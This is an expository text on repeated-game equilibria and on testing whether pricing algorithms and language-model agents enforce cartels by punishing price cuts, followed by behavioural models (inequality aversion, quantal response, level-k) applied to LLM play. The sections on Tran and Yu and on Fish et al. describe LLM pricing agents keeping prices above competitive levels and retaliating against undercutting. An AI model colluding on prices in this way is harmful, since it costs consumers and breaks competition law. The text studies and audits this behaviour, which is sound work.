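Repetition greatly enlarges the set of equilibria. Game theorists call this result the folk theorem because they knew it by the 1950s, before anyone had published a proof. In an infinitely repeated game with patient players, almost any average payoffs can arise in a Nash equilibrium. The players' actions must be able to produce those payoffs, and each player must get more than it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can always secure 1 point a round by defecting.

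The outcomes can be quite unequal. Suppose Row and Column both cooperate in odd rounds, while in even rounds Row defects and Column cooperates. Row averages 4 points a round and Column 1.5. If any deviation leads both to defect forever, Column does better by following the pattern, provided it cares enough about later rounds. Shaki, Hartman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Really Playing?*, prove a similar theorem for AI systems that each advise many people, using approximate rather than exact equilibria.

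A tester who asks only whether an outcome could be an equilibrium of the repeated game will therefore pass nearly every outcome. It is more useful to ask what would happen after a deviation.

### Checking a punishment one action at a time

The discount factor δ is the weight a player gives to the next round relative to the current one. It can represent impatience or the probability that the game continues. Suppose both players use grim trigger, a strategy of cooperating until either player defects and then defecting forever.

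The tester does not need to try all of the players' infinitely many alternative strategies. By the one-shot deviation principle, a pair of strategies in such a game is subgame perfect exactly when no player can gain by changing one action at any point in the game and then returning to its strategy. The tester also has to check points that play never reaches, because subgame perfection applies there too.

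With grim trigger there are only two kinds of point to check. If nobody has defected yet, cooperating is worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ),

and defecting is worth 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when δ is one half or more. If somebody has already defected, both players are supposed to defect. A player who cooperates instead gets 0 rather than 1 in that round and changes nothing afterwards, so carrying out the punishment is always in its interest.

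The same calculation gives the patience that a permanent punishment requires in other games:

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N),

where D is the payoff from the best one-round deviation, C is the payoff from cooperating and N is the payoff during the punishment. Here it is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or one half.

Tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last action, passes only half of this check. If one player defects once and then returns to the strategy, the two take turns defecting, and the deviator gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. When δ is above two-thirds, this is worse than getting 3 every round, so a patient player has no reason to defect. But the victim also gets 5, 0, 5, 0 by retaliating and 3 every round by forgiving, so a player patient enough to be deterred from defecting would also rather forgive. Two patient tit-for-tat players are therefore in a Nash equilibrium, but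 not a subgame perfect one, because neither would want to carry out its threat to retaliate.

### Copying a market and cutting a price

Economists have applied this reasoning to software that sets prices. Competing firms that keep prices high have a cartel only if they would punish a firm that undercut the others. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues forced pricing algorithms to deviate and recorded how their rivals responded. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) turns that experiment into a comparison between two copies of the same market and also applies it to language models.

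In the pricing game, two firms each pay $1 per unit and set a price every period. Customers move gradually towards the cheaper firm. The single-period Nash price is $1.47, and the monopoly price, which maximises the firms' combined profit, is $1.93. At the monopoly price, each firm earns 1.51 times its Nash profit. A firm that undercuts a rival at that price can earn about 1.85 times its Nash profit for one period. By the formula above, the threat of a permanent return to the Nash price deters undercutting when δ is at least 0.4, so firms don't need to be very patient to keep prices high.

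The test has six steps:

1. Pause a running market and copy it, along with each agent's history and notes.
2. In the copy, override one firm's price for one period, for example with a 10 percent cut.
3. Continue both versions with the same random draws.
4. Divide the fall in the rival's price by the size of the cut.
5. Compare this response with that of a firm that only maximises its current profit.
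6. Compare the deviator's discounted profit in the two versions.

Suppose both firms charge $1.81 and the tester cuts one firm's price to $1.63. If the rival also drops to $1.63 in the next period, its response is 1, a full match. Even a firm that isn't punishing the cut would lower its price somewhat, because its most profitable price falls when its rival charges less. At these prices, a firm that cared only about current profit would lower its price by about 8 cents after an 18-cent cut, a response of 0.43. Only a response above 0.43 counts as evidence of punishment.

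The shared random draws matter because language models don't always give the same answer to the same prompt. When Tran and Yu copied a market and forced no deviation, the two versions agreed in 94 to 98 percent of calls to a model they ran themselves, but in only 23 to 45 percent of calls through OpenAI's interface. These mismatches add noise to the results but don't bias them.

Tran and Yu added three controls. The first uses placebo agents that care only about the current period, so they have no reason to punish anyone. The second changes the currency unit, multiplying all prices and costs by ten. This doesn't move any equilibrium relative to the Nash and monopoly prices, so an agent whose relative position changes is following a rule about numbers. The third instructs some agents to punish, to check that the test detects it. One of these, Qwen3-8B, was told to hold the monopoly price and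 answer any undercutting with a period at the Nash price. When the forced deviation was the most profitable one, from $1.93 to about $1.66, Qwen3-8B cut its own price by 1.72 per unit of the deviation, as its instructions imply.

The table below gives the main pricing results. Gains are in units of one period's Nash profit. An agent that maximised only current profit would respond by about 0.3 to 0.4.

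| Agents | Profit relative to Nash | Rival's response per unit of cut | Deviator's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with instructions to punish | 1.51 | 1.72 | −2.19 |
| Q-learners | about 1.44 | 1.30 | −0.87 in a repeat run |
| Qwen3-0.6B after training against tit-for-tat | 1.50 | 0.00 | +0.39 |
| Qwen3-0.6B after training against a cheater | 1.49 | 1.00 | −0.18 |
| Qwen3-0.6B after training against itself | 1.05 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
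| GPT-5.2 | 1.14 | 1.01 | −0.49, not clearly below zero |

The tester needs to measure both the rival's response to a price cut and the gain from it. With the model that trained against itself, a price cut lost money even though the rival did not respond, because prices were already close to the Nash level.

### What the Q-learners' price cuts mean

The Q-learners could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the previous period. After 2.5 million periods, Tran and Yu stopped the learning and forced one learner to cut its price. The rival cut its own price by 1.30 for every 1.00 the deviator cut, and the deviation was unprofitable. This agrees with Calvano and colleagues' earlier finding that such algorithms learn to reward high prices and punish low ones.

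Researchers disagree about what the response shows. Andréa Epivent and Xavier Lambin found in 2024 that Q-learners also start price wars after a rival *raises* its price. Tran and Yu also found that after a 10 percent rise, the rival cut its price by 1.26 per unit of the rise. A firm that raises its price loses customers to its rival, so the rival has no reason to punish it. The learners seem to react to any departure from the prices they are used to. Some researchers attribute the high prices to the way the algorithms learn.

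A firm that undercuts loses money whatever the reason for its rival's response. Tran and Yu therefore call the response enforcement whenever it is stronger than a best responder's would be and makes the deviation unprofitable, regardless of the rule behind it. This definition is sensible for judging whether a high price will last. The myopic Q-learners showed no clear response to price cuts or rises, which suggests that the price wars depend on valuing future profits and aren't produced by the algorithm alone.

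The definition does not require the punisher to act in its own interest, but subgame perfection does. A tester could check whether the punisher does so by running another copy of the market in which the first firm cuts its price and the tester holds the rival's price fixed. If the rival earns more than it did by punishing, the punishment was against its own interest, even if it was an effective deterrent.

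In a second market, high profits did not depend on the threat of punishment. Traders who know an asset's value choose how much of it to buy or sell, and large orders move the price against them, so a cartel of such traders would place smaller orders. Tran and Yu's Q-learners went 86 percent of the way from the Nash level of trading to the cartel level. But when one of them traded more aggressively, the other never reacted, and the deviation gained 23 percent of a period's Nash profit. Random noise had made some aggressive orders look unprofitable early on, and the learners had stopped trying them. Myopic learners, which punishment can't deter because they ignore future profits, traded even less. When the learners received information about what their untried orders would have earned, the apparent cartel disappeared.

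### Two pairs with the same prices

The two pairs with profits of about 1.5 times Nash are the clearest case for forcing deviations. Tran and Yu trained Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when they lead to higher profits. The model learned to keep prices high against a rival that copied its last price. When the rival instead cheated by undercutting the monopoly price by 10 to 25 percent in about half of all periods, the model learned to match the rival's last price.

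The researchers then paired each trained model with a copy of itself. Both pairs charged almost exactly $2.00, twice their cost, in nearly every period. Someone who saw only the prices and profits could not tell the pairs apart.

When the researchers cut one firm's price to $1.80, the model trained against tit-for-tat did not respond, and the deviating firm gained 0.39 of a period's Nash profit. Tit-for-tat never cuts its price first, so the model had never needed to respond to a cut during training. The model trained against the cheater matched the cut in full, the lower price tended to persist, and the deviating firm lost 0.18 of a period's Nash profit. This model had learned to match cuts because matching was profitable against the cheater, and matching also happened to deter cheating by its own copy.

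The deterrent is weak. A cut to $1.80 earns the deviator an extra 0.395 in that period. If the rival copies the cut one period later, when the deviator has gone back to $2.00, the deviator loses 0.434. If the two keep alternating cuts this way, as two tit-for-tat players would, the first cut loses money in the long run only if δ is above 0.395/0.434, or 0.91. The result also depends on the length of the test. With δ at 0.95, the alternating cuts cost the deviator 0.18 over an unlimited future but earn it 0.20 over nine periods, because it has the lower price in five of the nine.

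Small price cuts were profitable even when the rival matched them, because the price of $2.00 is above the monopoly price and both firms earn slightly more if both lower their prices a little. The two firms are therefore not at a Nash equilibrium, although cuts of 20 percent were clearly unprofitable.

The training also did not reliably produce enforcement. Tran and Yu repeated it nine times with different random seeds. Seven of the resulting pairs kept prices high, and in four of those the 10 percent cut lost money, though only narrowly in two cases. In the other two runs, the copies drove each other's prices down to cost or below. With nine runs, the true share of enforcing pairs could be anywhere from 14 to 79 percent. When the currency changed so that prices were ten times higher, three of the four enforcing pairs lowered their relative prices, and two of them fell below the Nash level.

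### GPT-5.2 and the evidence from recorded prices

Tran and Yu tested nine prompted language models in the pricing game without training them or telling them to punish, and only GPT-5.2 punished. It matched a 10 percent price cut almost exactly, with a response of 1.01, where 1 is an exact match and a best responder would score 0.37. Even if the three tests in each session provided no more information than one, GPT-5.2's response would be at least 0.77. A placebo version told to care only about current profit had a response of 0.45, close to a best response.

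But only two of GPT-5.2's eight sessions settled at cartel-like prices, and average profit was not significantly above the Nash level. In another session, both firms held a price of about $2.56 for more than 90 periods, far above the monopoly price, and earned only 61 percent of the Nash profit. One plan in that session was to match any cut below $2.55 and return to $2.56 once the rival did. Judged by price alone, this session would be the most collusive, though both firms would have gained from lower prices.

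The researchers then changed one sentence in one of the two cartel-like sessions so that only current profit counted. The model had the same history and the same written plan to match price cuts, but it responded by only 0.40 per unit. The deviator still lost about as much as before, partly because its own later prices also changed. For GPT-5.2, the size of the response is therefore better evidence of punishment than the deviator's loss.

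These experiments reuse the set-up of *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), which found that language models keep prices above the competitive level. According to Tran and Yu, Fish et al. inferred punishment partly from a positive correlation between a firm's price and its rival's previous price. They also examined what the models wrote and restarted the models with altered plans.

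The correlation is weak evidence of punishment because a firm that only maximises current profit also charges more when its rival does. Tran and Yu told the model gpt-oss-20b to ignore future profit and still got a coefficient of 0.21, twice what Fish and colleagues had found for GPT-4. The method would therefore have found punishment in a model that had been given no reason to punish. It also cannot detect punishment when prices hardly move, so it would have missed the enforcing pair at $2.00.

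The models' written reasoning did not always match their behavior. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46 percent of its responses and did retaliate, while open models mentioned them in up to 16 percent of responses but did not retaliate.

Tran and Yu did not test GPT-4, and their sessions were a third to a half as long as the original ones. Their results show that the price correlation can't establish punishment, but GPT-4 may still have punished its rivals. Altering the plans and observing the effect gives better evidence than the correlation, but it doesn't show how a firm reacts when a rival undercuts it.

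### Asking a model for its whole strategy

With language models, a tester can also describe a deviation in the prompt and ask the model what it would do next. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) did this for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1. They called the actions L and R to avoid familiar words. They asked each model what it would do in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, repeating each question 50 times. The answers give a complete strategy for a player that remembers one round, including its reactions to outcomes that might never occur.

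The researchers then sorted the strategies into classes. A strategy is a Nash equilibrium if no opponent can earn more against it than it earns against a copy of itself. It is a partner if it also always cooperates with its copy. A rival strategy never earns less than its opponent.

All five models produced partner strategies for a game that never ends. GPT-4o used grim trigger. Claude Sonnet 4 used Forgiver, which defects only if the other player has just exploited it. Llama 3.3 70B usually cooperated again after mutual defection, and sometimes after being exploited. When the game had a 1 percent chance of ending after each round, only GPT-4o's and Llama's strategies were still Nash equilibria.

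A strategy can fail the test by a very small margin. Against Forgiver, a player that always defects gets 5 points in the first round, 1 in the second when Forgiver retaliates, and continues to alternate between the two. This averages 3 points a round, the same as cooperating. If the game may end after any round, the defector gains slightly because each 5 comes before the 1. With a 1 percent chance of ending after each round, the game lasts 100 rounds on average, and the defector gains about one point over the 300 that steady cooperation would earn. Claude's strategy fails the exact test at any positive chance of ending, but in this case its copy could raise its payoff by only a third of a percent by switching strategy.

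Pal and colleagues next told the models the chance that the game would end after each round, and varied it from 1 to 50 percent. A higher chance shortens the expected future, which reduces the incentive to cooperate. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 cooperated less as the chance rose, but their strategies were not Nash equilibria at any of these values. Claude kept using Forgiver, which was never an equilibrium either. Llama used grim trigger throughout, which remains an equilibrium up to a chance of exactly 50 percent, where δ is one half. Llama therefore passed every equilibrium test without responding to the incentive, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 failed every test despite responding in the expected direction.

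In another experiment, each player got 10 for mutual cooperation and *x* for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 10 + *x* and a lone cooperator got nothing. An opponent who always defects against Forgiver alternates between 10 + *x* and *x*, averaging 5 + *x*, so Forgiver can't sustain cooperation once *x* exceeds 5. Claude kept using Forgiver until *x* reached 10. GPT-4o switched to grim trigger as *x* rose, which sustains cooperation whenever δ is at least *x*/10. GPT-4o's strategies remained partners for most values of *x*.

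The models also played games of exactly ten rounds, which makes the last round a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is dominant. GPT-5 defected in the last round of every game, and the other four models cooperated to the end. Those four may not have been trying to maximise their points. With the instruction to maximise their own points added to the original prompt, Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini switched to defecting almost always.

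Eliciting a strategy this way takes little compute and covers every outcome of the last round, while a forced deviation covers only one. But the strategy elicited depends on how much history the tester describes. When Pal and colleagues described the last two rounds instead of one, Gemini's and Llama's strategies were no longer Nash equilibria, and Claude kept retaliating for an extra round. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer models may use different strategies.

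### Slow punishers and markets that nobody can copy

A one-period deviation can miss punishment that comes only after repeated or large offences. Suppose a firm ignores a rival's price cut unless it lasts three periods. If the tester forces a cut for only one period, the firm does not respond and the deviation is profitable. The tester then wrongly concludes that nobody is enforcing the high price, when a cut lasting three periods would have been punished.

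Some of Tran and Yu's trained models behaved similarly. The researchers had inserted price wars into the training of Qwen3-4B, a somewhat larger model. In one run, its copies alternated in making a 10 percent cut, which made the cut profitable, but a 20 percent cut set off a price war that cost the deviator up to five periods of Nash profit. In another run, a 20 percent cut led to a price war in period 3, but in period 51, when the firms had been charging $2.00, the rival only matched it. The tester should therefore vary the size, length and timing of the deviation.

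Agents also need to see a deviation to punish it reliably. In the trading market, models instructed to punish responded clearly to deviations when they could see each other's orders. When they saw only the total of all orders, including random ones, they often punished when nobody had deviated, and their response to a real deviation was too weak to detect. A null result in such a market is therefore weak evidence about the agents' intentions.

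Copying the market is the hardest requirement to meet outside a laboratory. A tester can duplicate a simulated market and the language models in it, but a deployed pricing agent has competitors, customers and data feeds that the tester doesn't control. Tran and Yu suggest either rebuilding the market in a sandbox or forcing deviations in some markets and comparing them with similar ones, though the comparison would give less precise results. A regulator with access only to past prices could instead calculate the firms' regret over time, but those prices may never include the undercutting that would show whether a cartel punishes firms for it.

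## Finding out why a test failed

An agent that passes up a gain, in a one-off game or after play has settled, may still be responding to its incentives as it sees them. It may care about something that the payoff table leaves out, or misjudge what the others will do. It may know the better action but sometimes choose another by mistake. Or it may follow the others' reasoning for only a step or two. Any of these four can produce the same failed test, so the tester needs a further observation to tell them apart.

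| Possible cause | What the tester can do | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs missing from the table | Find a choice in which beliefs don't matter | The agent still picks the option that pays it less |
| Wrong beliefs | Tell the agent what the others will do | It now picks a best response |
| Noisy choice | Vary the cost of a mistake | Cheap mistakes are more common than expensive ones |
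| Limited depth of reasoning | Change the game so that each step of reasoning gives a new answer | Choices move to the new answers |

With software agents, the tester should first check that the recorded choices are the agent's own. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects its first version, which had limited each answer to 1,024 tokens. Reasoning models often reached the limit before they answered, and the software recorded a default move instead. In one game, default moves made up 99.5 percent of Kimi K2's results and 86 percent of GPT-5-mini's. In the auction, the default was the equilibrium bid, so a model that gave no answer could pass the test.

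### Payoffs the tester left out

In ultimatum games, proposers offer about 40 percent of the money on average, and responders reject 15 to 20 percent of offers. The responder's choice is more informative because she moves last and knows the offer, so mistaken beliefs about what the proposer will do can't explain a rejection. If she turns down money, either she cares about something besides money or she made a mistake.

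Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 that people dislike unequal outcomes, particularly when they are the ones behind. In their formula, a player's payoff is

own money − α × (how far the other is ahead) − β × (how far the player is ahead).

If the proposer offers a share *s* below one half, accepting is worth s − α(1 − 2s) to the responder and rejecting is worth zero. She therefore accepts when *s* is at least α/(1 + 2α), which is a quarter when α is one half and a third when α is 1. Even a selfish proposer will offer a lot if he expects such responders, so gifts in the dictator game are better evidence of what proposers care about.

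This kind of explanation can account for any result if the tester is free to choose the payoff function. If a player cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma, the tester can say that the player gets a bonus of 3 points from cooperating. If the player defects next time, the tester can remove the bonus. Because the tester can adjust the theory to fit either choice, it can't be used to predict what the player will do.

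The remedy is to estimate the extra payoff in one game and use it in another. A responder who rejects 20 percent of the money but accepts 30 percent has an α between 1/3 and 3/4. If the rules change so that a rejection costs her the money but lets the proposer keep his, rejecting would leave her poorer and further behind, so the formula predicts that she will accept any positive offer. If she still rejects one, the formula is wrong about her.

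The formula fails some tests of this kind. A payoff function that depends only on the final amounts can't explain why the responders in Falk's experiments cared about what else the proposer could have offered. Linear inequality aversion also implies that a dictator gives either half or nothing, depending on whether β is above or below one half, yet many dictators give something in between. In one respect these failures support the approach, because they show that a payoff function with fixed parameters can be refuted.

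### Beliefs that play never corrects

A Nash equilibrium requires each player's strategy to be a best response to what the others would actually do. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines an equilibrium in which players' beliefs must be correct only about what happens in the course of play. An agent may therefore choose a best response to a mistaken view of the others and never find out that it is mistaken, as may have happened to the first movers in Best Shot.

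The grabbing game from McKelvey and Palfrey's *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (1992), usually called the centipede game, shows how a false belief can cost a player money. At move 2, the second player can grab $0.80. If she passes, she gets $0.40 when the first player grabs next, and $3.20 when he passes and she grabs at the last move. Passing is better if the chance that he passes is above one in seven:

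0.40(1 − q) + 3.20q > 0.80, so q > 1/7.

In the experiment, first players who reached move 3 passed more than one time in seven. A second player who always grabs at move 2 because she expects almost nobody to pass therefore earns less than she would by passing, but she never sees the later moves, so she can't learn from them that her expectation is wrong.

A selfish player and a generous one will also gather different evidence. The generous player passes, sees that others sometimes pass too, and learns to trust them, while the selfish player grabs early and never finds out what would have come next. One centipede experiment ran for forty rounds to see whether this difference would last. When players chose their grabbing move in advance and saw only the results of their own matches, selfish players kept grabbing earlier than others, out of a mistrust that the data did not justify. The gap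 shrank when the experimenters also showed players statistics about everyone's play. Because the payoffs were the same in both conditions, the change came from the added information rather than from a preference for grabbing early.

Publishing statistics works only if play can be repeated. For a single encounter, the tester can ask agents what they expect their opponents to do, or fix the opponents' play and tell the agents what it is. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) did both with 72 students, who played a guessing game. Each player picks a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to some fraction of the average, such as two-thirds, wins the prize.

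With two players, beliefs don't matter. The target is always below the average of the two numbers, so the lower number wins, and zero can never do worse than any other choice. With three or more players, the best guess depends on what the others guess, and everyone choosing zero is the equilibrium. Barak and Costa-Gomes used three checks to identify students who reasoned well:

- whether they chose zero in at least one two-player game;
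- whether they chose a best response when told the opponents' numbers;
- whether their own guess in a two-player game was a best response to the distribution of guesses they had predicted.

Only 12 of the 72 passed all three checks. The second and third are useful for diagnosis. If someone can't find the best response to numbers on the screen, even with a calculator, wrong beliefs are not the main problem. If someone can, and acts on their own predictions, but those predictions are far from what others did, the problem is their beliefs. The third check is weaker than the second because people may adjust their stated predictions to justify a guess they have already made. Giving an agent its opponents' choices avoids this, and is easy with an LLM agent.

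The students also played the three-player game, with a target of two-thirds of the average, against ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. Their average guess fell from 29 against other students to 23 against the models. The payoffs and the people were the same, so the change came from what they expected of their opponents. Those who guessed zero said they expected the models to reason well or to cooperate, but both models had guessed 50.

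The mistaken belief didn't reduce the students' payoffs. Any guess below 50 beats two guesses of 50. If the third guess is zero, for instance, the target is 22.2, which is closer to zero than to 50. A student who guessed zero therefore had a deviation gain of zero despite being completely wrong about the opponents. Asking people for their predictions can reveal a false belief of this kind, which a payoff test can't detect.

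### Noisy choice

The third explanation is that agents know roughly what is best and sometimes choose something else. The usual way to model this is the logit rule, in which the probability of choosing an action *a* is

P(a) = exp(λu(a)) ÷ the sum of exp(λu(b)) over all available actions *b*,

where u(a) is the action's expected payoff and λ is the agent's precision. With λ at zero, the agent ignores payoffs and chooses at random. As λ grows, its behaviour approaches a best response. When there are only two actions and one pays *d* more than the other, the agent chooses the better one with probability 1/(1 + exp(−λd)). At a precision of 10, a gap of 0.11 means that the agent gets it right 75 percent of the time, and a gap of 0.5 means that it does so more than 99 percent of the time. (Precision depends on the unit of payoff. If the tester switches from dollars to cents, λ has to fall by a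 factor of 100 to describe the same behaviour.)

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey turned this rule into an equilibrium concept in 1995. In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), every agent chooses by this rule, with expected payoffs based on the others' actual, noisy behaviour. Agents therefore make mistakes but have correct beliefs. One player's errors change what is best for the others, so a little noise can change how everyone plays. In Goeree and Holt's matching-pennies game with the 320-cent prize, a precision of 0.05 for payoffs in cents gives an equilibrium in which Row plays Top 82 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent in Nash equilibrium. This closes most of the gap to the observed 96 percent, though no single precision raises the prediction much above 85 percent.

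Noise predicts that expensive mistakes are rare, but finding that they are rare doesn't show that noise caused them. Suppose that responders in a $10 ultimatum game care only about money and choose by a logit rule with a precision of 0.43 per dollar. They will reject $4 about 15 percent of the time and $1 about 39 percent of the time, which looks a lot like a dislike of unfair offers. But this kind of noise can't produce a responder who rejects $1 more often than not, because the logit rule always gives the better action the higher probability. To separate the two explanations, the tester has to make the same low offer to the same person several times.

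QRE has often fitted experimental data better than Nash equilibrium. In its general form, QRE adds a random shock to the payoff of each action, and the agent picks the action with the highest total. The logit rule follows from one particular distribution of shocks. Philip Haile, Ali Hortaçsu and Grigory Kosenok objected to QRE's record in 2008 because the general form can fit any behaviour in a given game if the tester may choose any distribution. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum, 2018) takes up this objection.

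For example, suppose action A's payoff is 1 higher than action B's. A has no shock, and B's shock is +1.1 with probability 95 percent and −20.9 otherwise. The average shock is zero, as the theory requires, but the agent chooses the worse action 95 percent of the time. A smooth distribution with nearly the same shape has the same effect. When the shock distribution can be chosen this freely, a good fit is no evidence that agents respond to payoffs.

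There are two ways to restore the theory's content. One is to require that, within a game, actions with higher expected payoffs are chosen more often. Theorists call QRE with this kind of restriction regular, and the logit version satisfies it. The other is to let the shocks have any distribution but insist that it stays the same when the payoffs change. Melo and colleagues tested the second restriction. If an agent plays two games that differ only in their payoffs, the restriction implies

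Σ (u′ⱼ − uⱼ)(π′ⱼ − πⱼ) ≥ 0,

where uⱼ and πⱼ are the expected payoff and the choice probability of action *j* in the first game, u′ⱼ and π′ⱼ are the same quantities in the second, and the sum runs over all actions. On balance, the agent has to shift towards the actions whose payoffs have improved. With more games, similar conditions apply to longer chains of comparisons.

Ninety-six students at the University of California, Irvine, played card games with three choices each. The four games differed only in Row's payoffs. Melo and colleagues checked 40 conditions and firmly rejected QRE for the pooled students, but when they tested each student separately, more than half were consistent with it.

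The individual results are less reassuring than they seem, because each student made only 40 choices, while the simulations that demonstrated the test's power used at least 1,000. Pooling can also mislead, because a group of people with different amounts of noise can fail a condition that each of them meets. The test also assumes that the students are risk-neutral and that only one equilibrium occurs in the data. The second assumption can fail. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted QRE to several language models and found that six games had more than one solution at the precision fitted to GPT-OSS.

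The fourth of the card games shows where noise fails as an explanation. Column played card 1 in 49 percent of rounds, card 2 in 15 percent and the Joker in 37 percent. Row's average payoffs follow from these shares:

| Row's card | Payoff against Column's 1, 2 and Joker | Average against actual play | Share of Row's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20, 30, 10 | 17.8 | 47% |
| 2 | 30, 10, 10 | 19.7 | 22% |
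| Joker | 10, 10, 30 | 17.3 | 31% |

Row players chose the best card least often, which no regular QRE allows at any precision. Goeree and Louis's M equilibrium is more permissive than QRE, but it rules this out too. It requires only that agents choose actions more often when they expect higher payoffs from them, and that their beliefs, right or wrong, rank the actions in the same order as the true payoffs do. It has no precision parameter to fit and predicts a range of outcomes instead of a single one. Row players' choices didn't follow the order of the payoffs, so as a group they must have been wrong about which card was best, or cared about something other than points.

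### Steps of reasoning

Card 1 is the best choice for a Row player who expects Column to pick at random, because it earns 20 on average and each of the other two cards earns 16.7. A Column player who expects card 1 should avoid card 2, and Column played card 2 in only 15 percent of rounds. We would expect this pattern if Row reasoned for one step and Column for two.

Level-k models describe this kind of reasoning. A level-0 player chooses without strategy, usually at random. A level-1 player chooses a best response to level 0, a level-2 player a best response to level 1, and so on. Every player above level 0 responds correctly to its beliefs, but those beliefs are wrong because it assumes the others reason for fewer steps than it does.

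The guessing game separates the levels well. Rosemarie Nagel studied it in 1995 with groups large enough that one person's guess barely moved the average. When the target is two-thirds of the average, random guesses average 50, so level 1 players guess 33, level 2 players guess 22, and players at higher levels guess closer to zero. First guesses in her experiment bunched around 33 and 22. When the target was half the average, they bunched around 25 and 12.5. If people had just liked certain numbers, their guesses would have bunched at the same numbers under both targets, and random errors would have spread the guesses more evenly.

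An average guess can't show any of this. In Barak and Costa-Gomes's three-player game, someone who expects the other two to average 50 hits the target by guessing about 29, and 29 was the average guess against other students. But the guesses had a standard deviation of 17, so most people were doing something else. A level also isn't a fixed measure of ability. The same students guessed lower against language models, apparently because they reasoned further when they expected more of their opponents.

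Vincent Crawford and Nagore Iriberri applied level-k to auctions in 2007. Avery and Kagel's auction illustrates their argument. Each bidder sees one of the two numbers that add up to the object's value (each between $1 and $4), and the winner pays the loser's bid. A level-1 bidder thinks the rival bids randomly, regardless of the rival's number. She therefore infers nothing about that number from winning, and bids the object's average value given her own number, which is that number plus $2.50. If she sees $1, she bids $3.50, while the equilibrium bid is $2. With that bid, she loses money whenever she beats an equilibrium bidder. She suffers this loss, known as the winner's curse, because she stops reasoning one step too early.

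A level-2 bidder behaves differently because she expects a level-1 rival, who sees *y* and bids y + 2.50. If she sees *x* and wins, she pays y + 2.50 for something worth x + y. Her profit is x − 2.50 whatever *y* is, so she should try to win every time when her number is above $2.50 and never when it is below. A tester can therefore compare individual bids with the model's distinct predictions for each level.

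However, level-k can't explain all overbidding. In the two-bidder private-value auction with values spread evenly from 0 to 1, a level-1 bidder who expects random bids over the same range maximises b(v − b) and bids half her value, as in equilibrium. The model explains overbidding in private-value auctions only when values are spread unevenly, and most experiments use evenly spread values.

Telling an agent how the others will play should remove both kinds of failure, because level-k is also a theory of wrong beliefs. The two differ in where the wrong belief comes from. A second player in the centipede game who always grabs at move 2 is missing an observation, and more data about others will correct her. A level-1 guesser has left out a step of reasoning, so she makes her error before any play has taken place, and she makes a predictable new error when the target changes.

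### Depth and precision in language models

Jia, Yuan and colleagues, in *LLM Strategic Reasoning* (2025), fitted both limited depth and noise to language models. In their model, the number of reasoning steps varies from one choice to the next with an average of τ, and each choice follows the logit rule with a precision of γ times the number of steps. They asked each language model to play each of 13 games 30 times and found the values of τ and γ that best matched its choices. These are some of the fitted depths in the baseline games:

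| Language model | Competitive | Cooperation | Mixed-motive | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.54 | 0.60 | 1.67 | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 4.74 | 2.80 | 0.14 | 2.85 |
| o3-mini | 1.31 | 3.55 | 3.35 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.08 | 3.55 | 2.72 | 0.52 |

The researchers conclude that o1-preview, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 reason most deeply overall, and that longer written reasoning isn't reliably deeper. They attribute the large differences between games to differences in reasoning style. For example, o1-preview tends to guard against the worst case, which suits competitive games.

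Several of these numbers probably don't measure depth of reasoning. The mixed-motive game that Jia and colleagues print is the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1. Defecting is dominant, so every level from 1 upwards defects, and the game can't distinguish one step of reasoning from ten. A fitted depth of 0.14 means that 87 percent of o1-preview's choices count as level 0, or random, so it defected at most 57 percent of the time. It may have cooperated because it cared about the other player's points. The fitted model doesn't include that motive, so cooperating for that reason lowers the estimated depth.

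The cooperation game has a similar problem. It is a stag hunt in which both players get 8 if both cooperate and 5 if both play safe. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 7. Against a random opponent, playing safe is worth 6 and cooperating is worth 4, so level 1 plays safe, and so does every higher level. A language model that always cooperated with a copy of itself would be playing the better of the game's two equilibria, but the fitted model can't give cooperation a probability above one half, so it would score this behaviour as random.

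Depth and precision can also compensate for each other. If precision (γ) is zero, all levels choose at random, and depth (τ) has no effect on the predicted choices. GLM-4's published precision is 0.000 in 12 of the 13 games, yet its fitted depths in those games range from 0.17 to 1.49. If its precision was really that low, these depths are meaningless. In the competitive game, o1-preview has the highest depth in the table but a precision of only 0.064. At five steps of reasoning, it would choose the better of two actions only 58 percent of the time if they differed by one point.

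A fitted parameter is more convincing if it predicts behaviour in a game that was not used to fit it. If o1-preview's two values from the competitive game also described it in the cooperation game, it would play safe there about 69 percent of the time. The values fitted to the cooperation game itself imply about 97 percent. By this measure the parameters do not carry over, at least for this model and these two games. This result is consistent with *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), which proposes that a language model keeps one level throughout a repeated game and that the level depends mainly on the category of game. A parameter might then predict behaviour in similar games and fail elsewhere.

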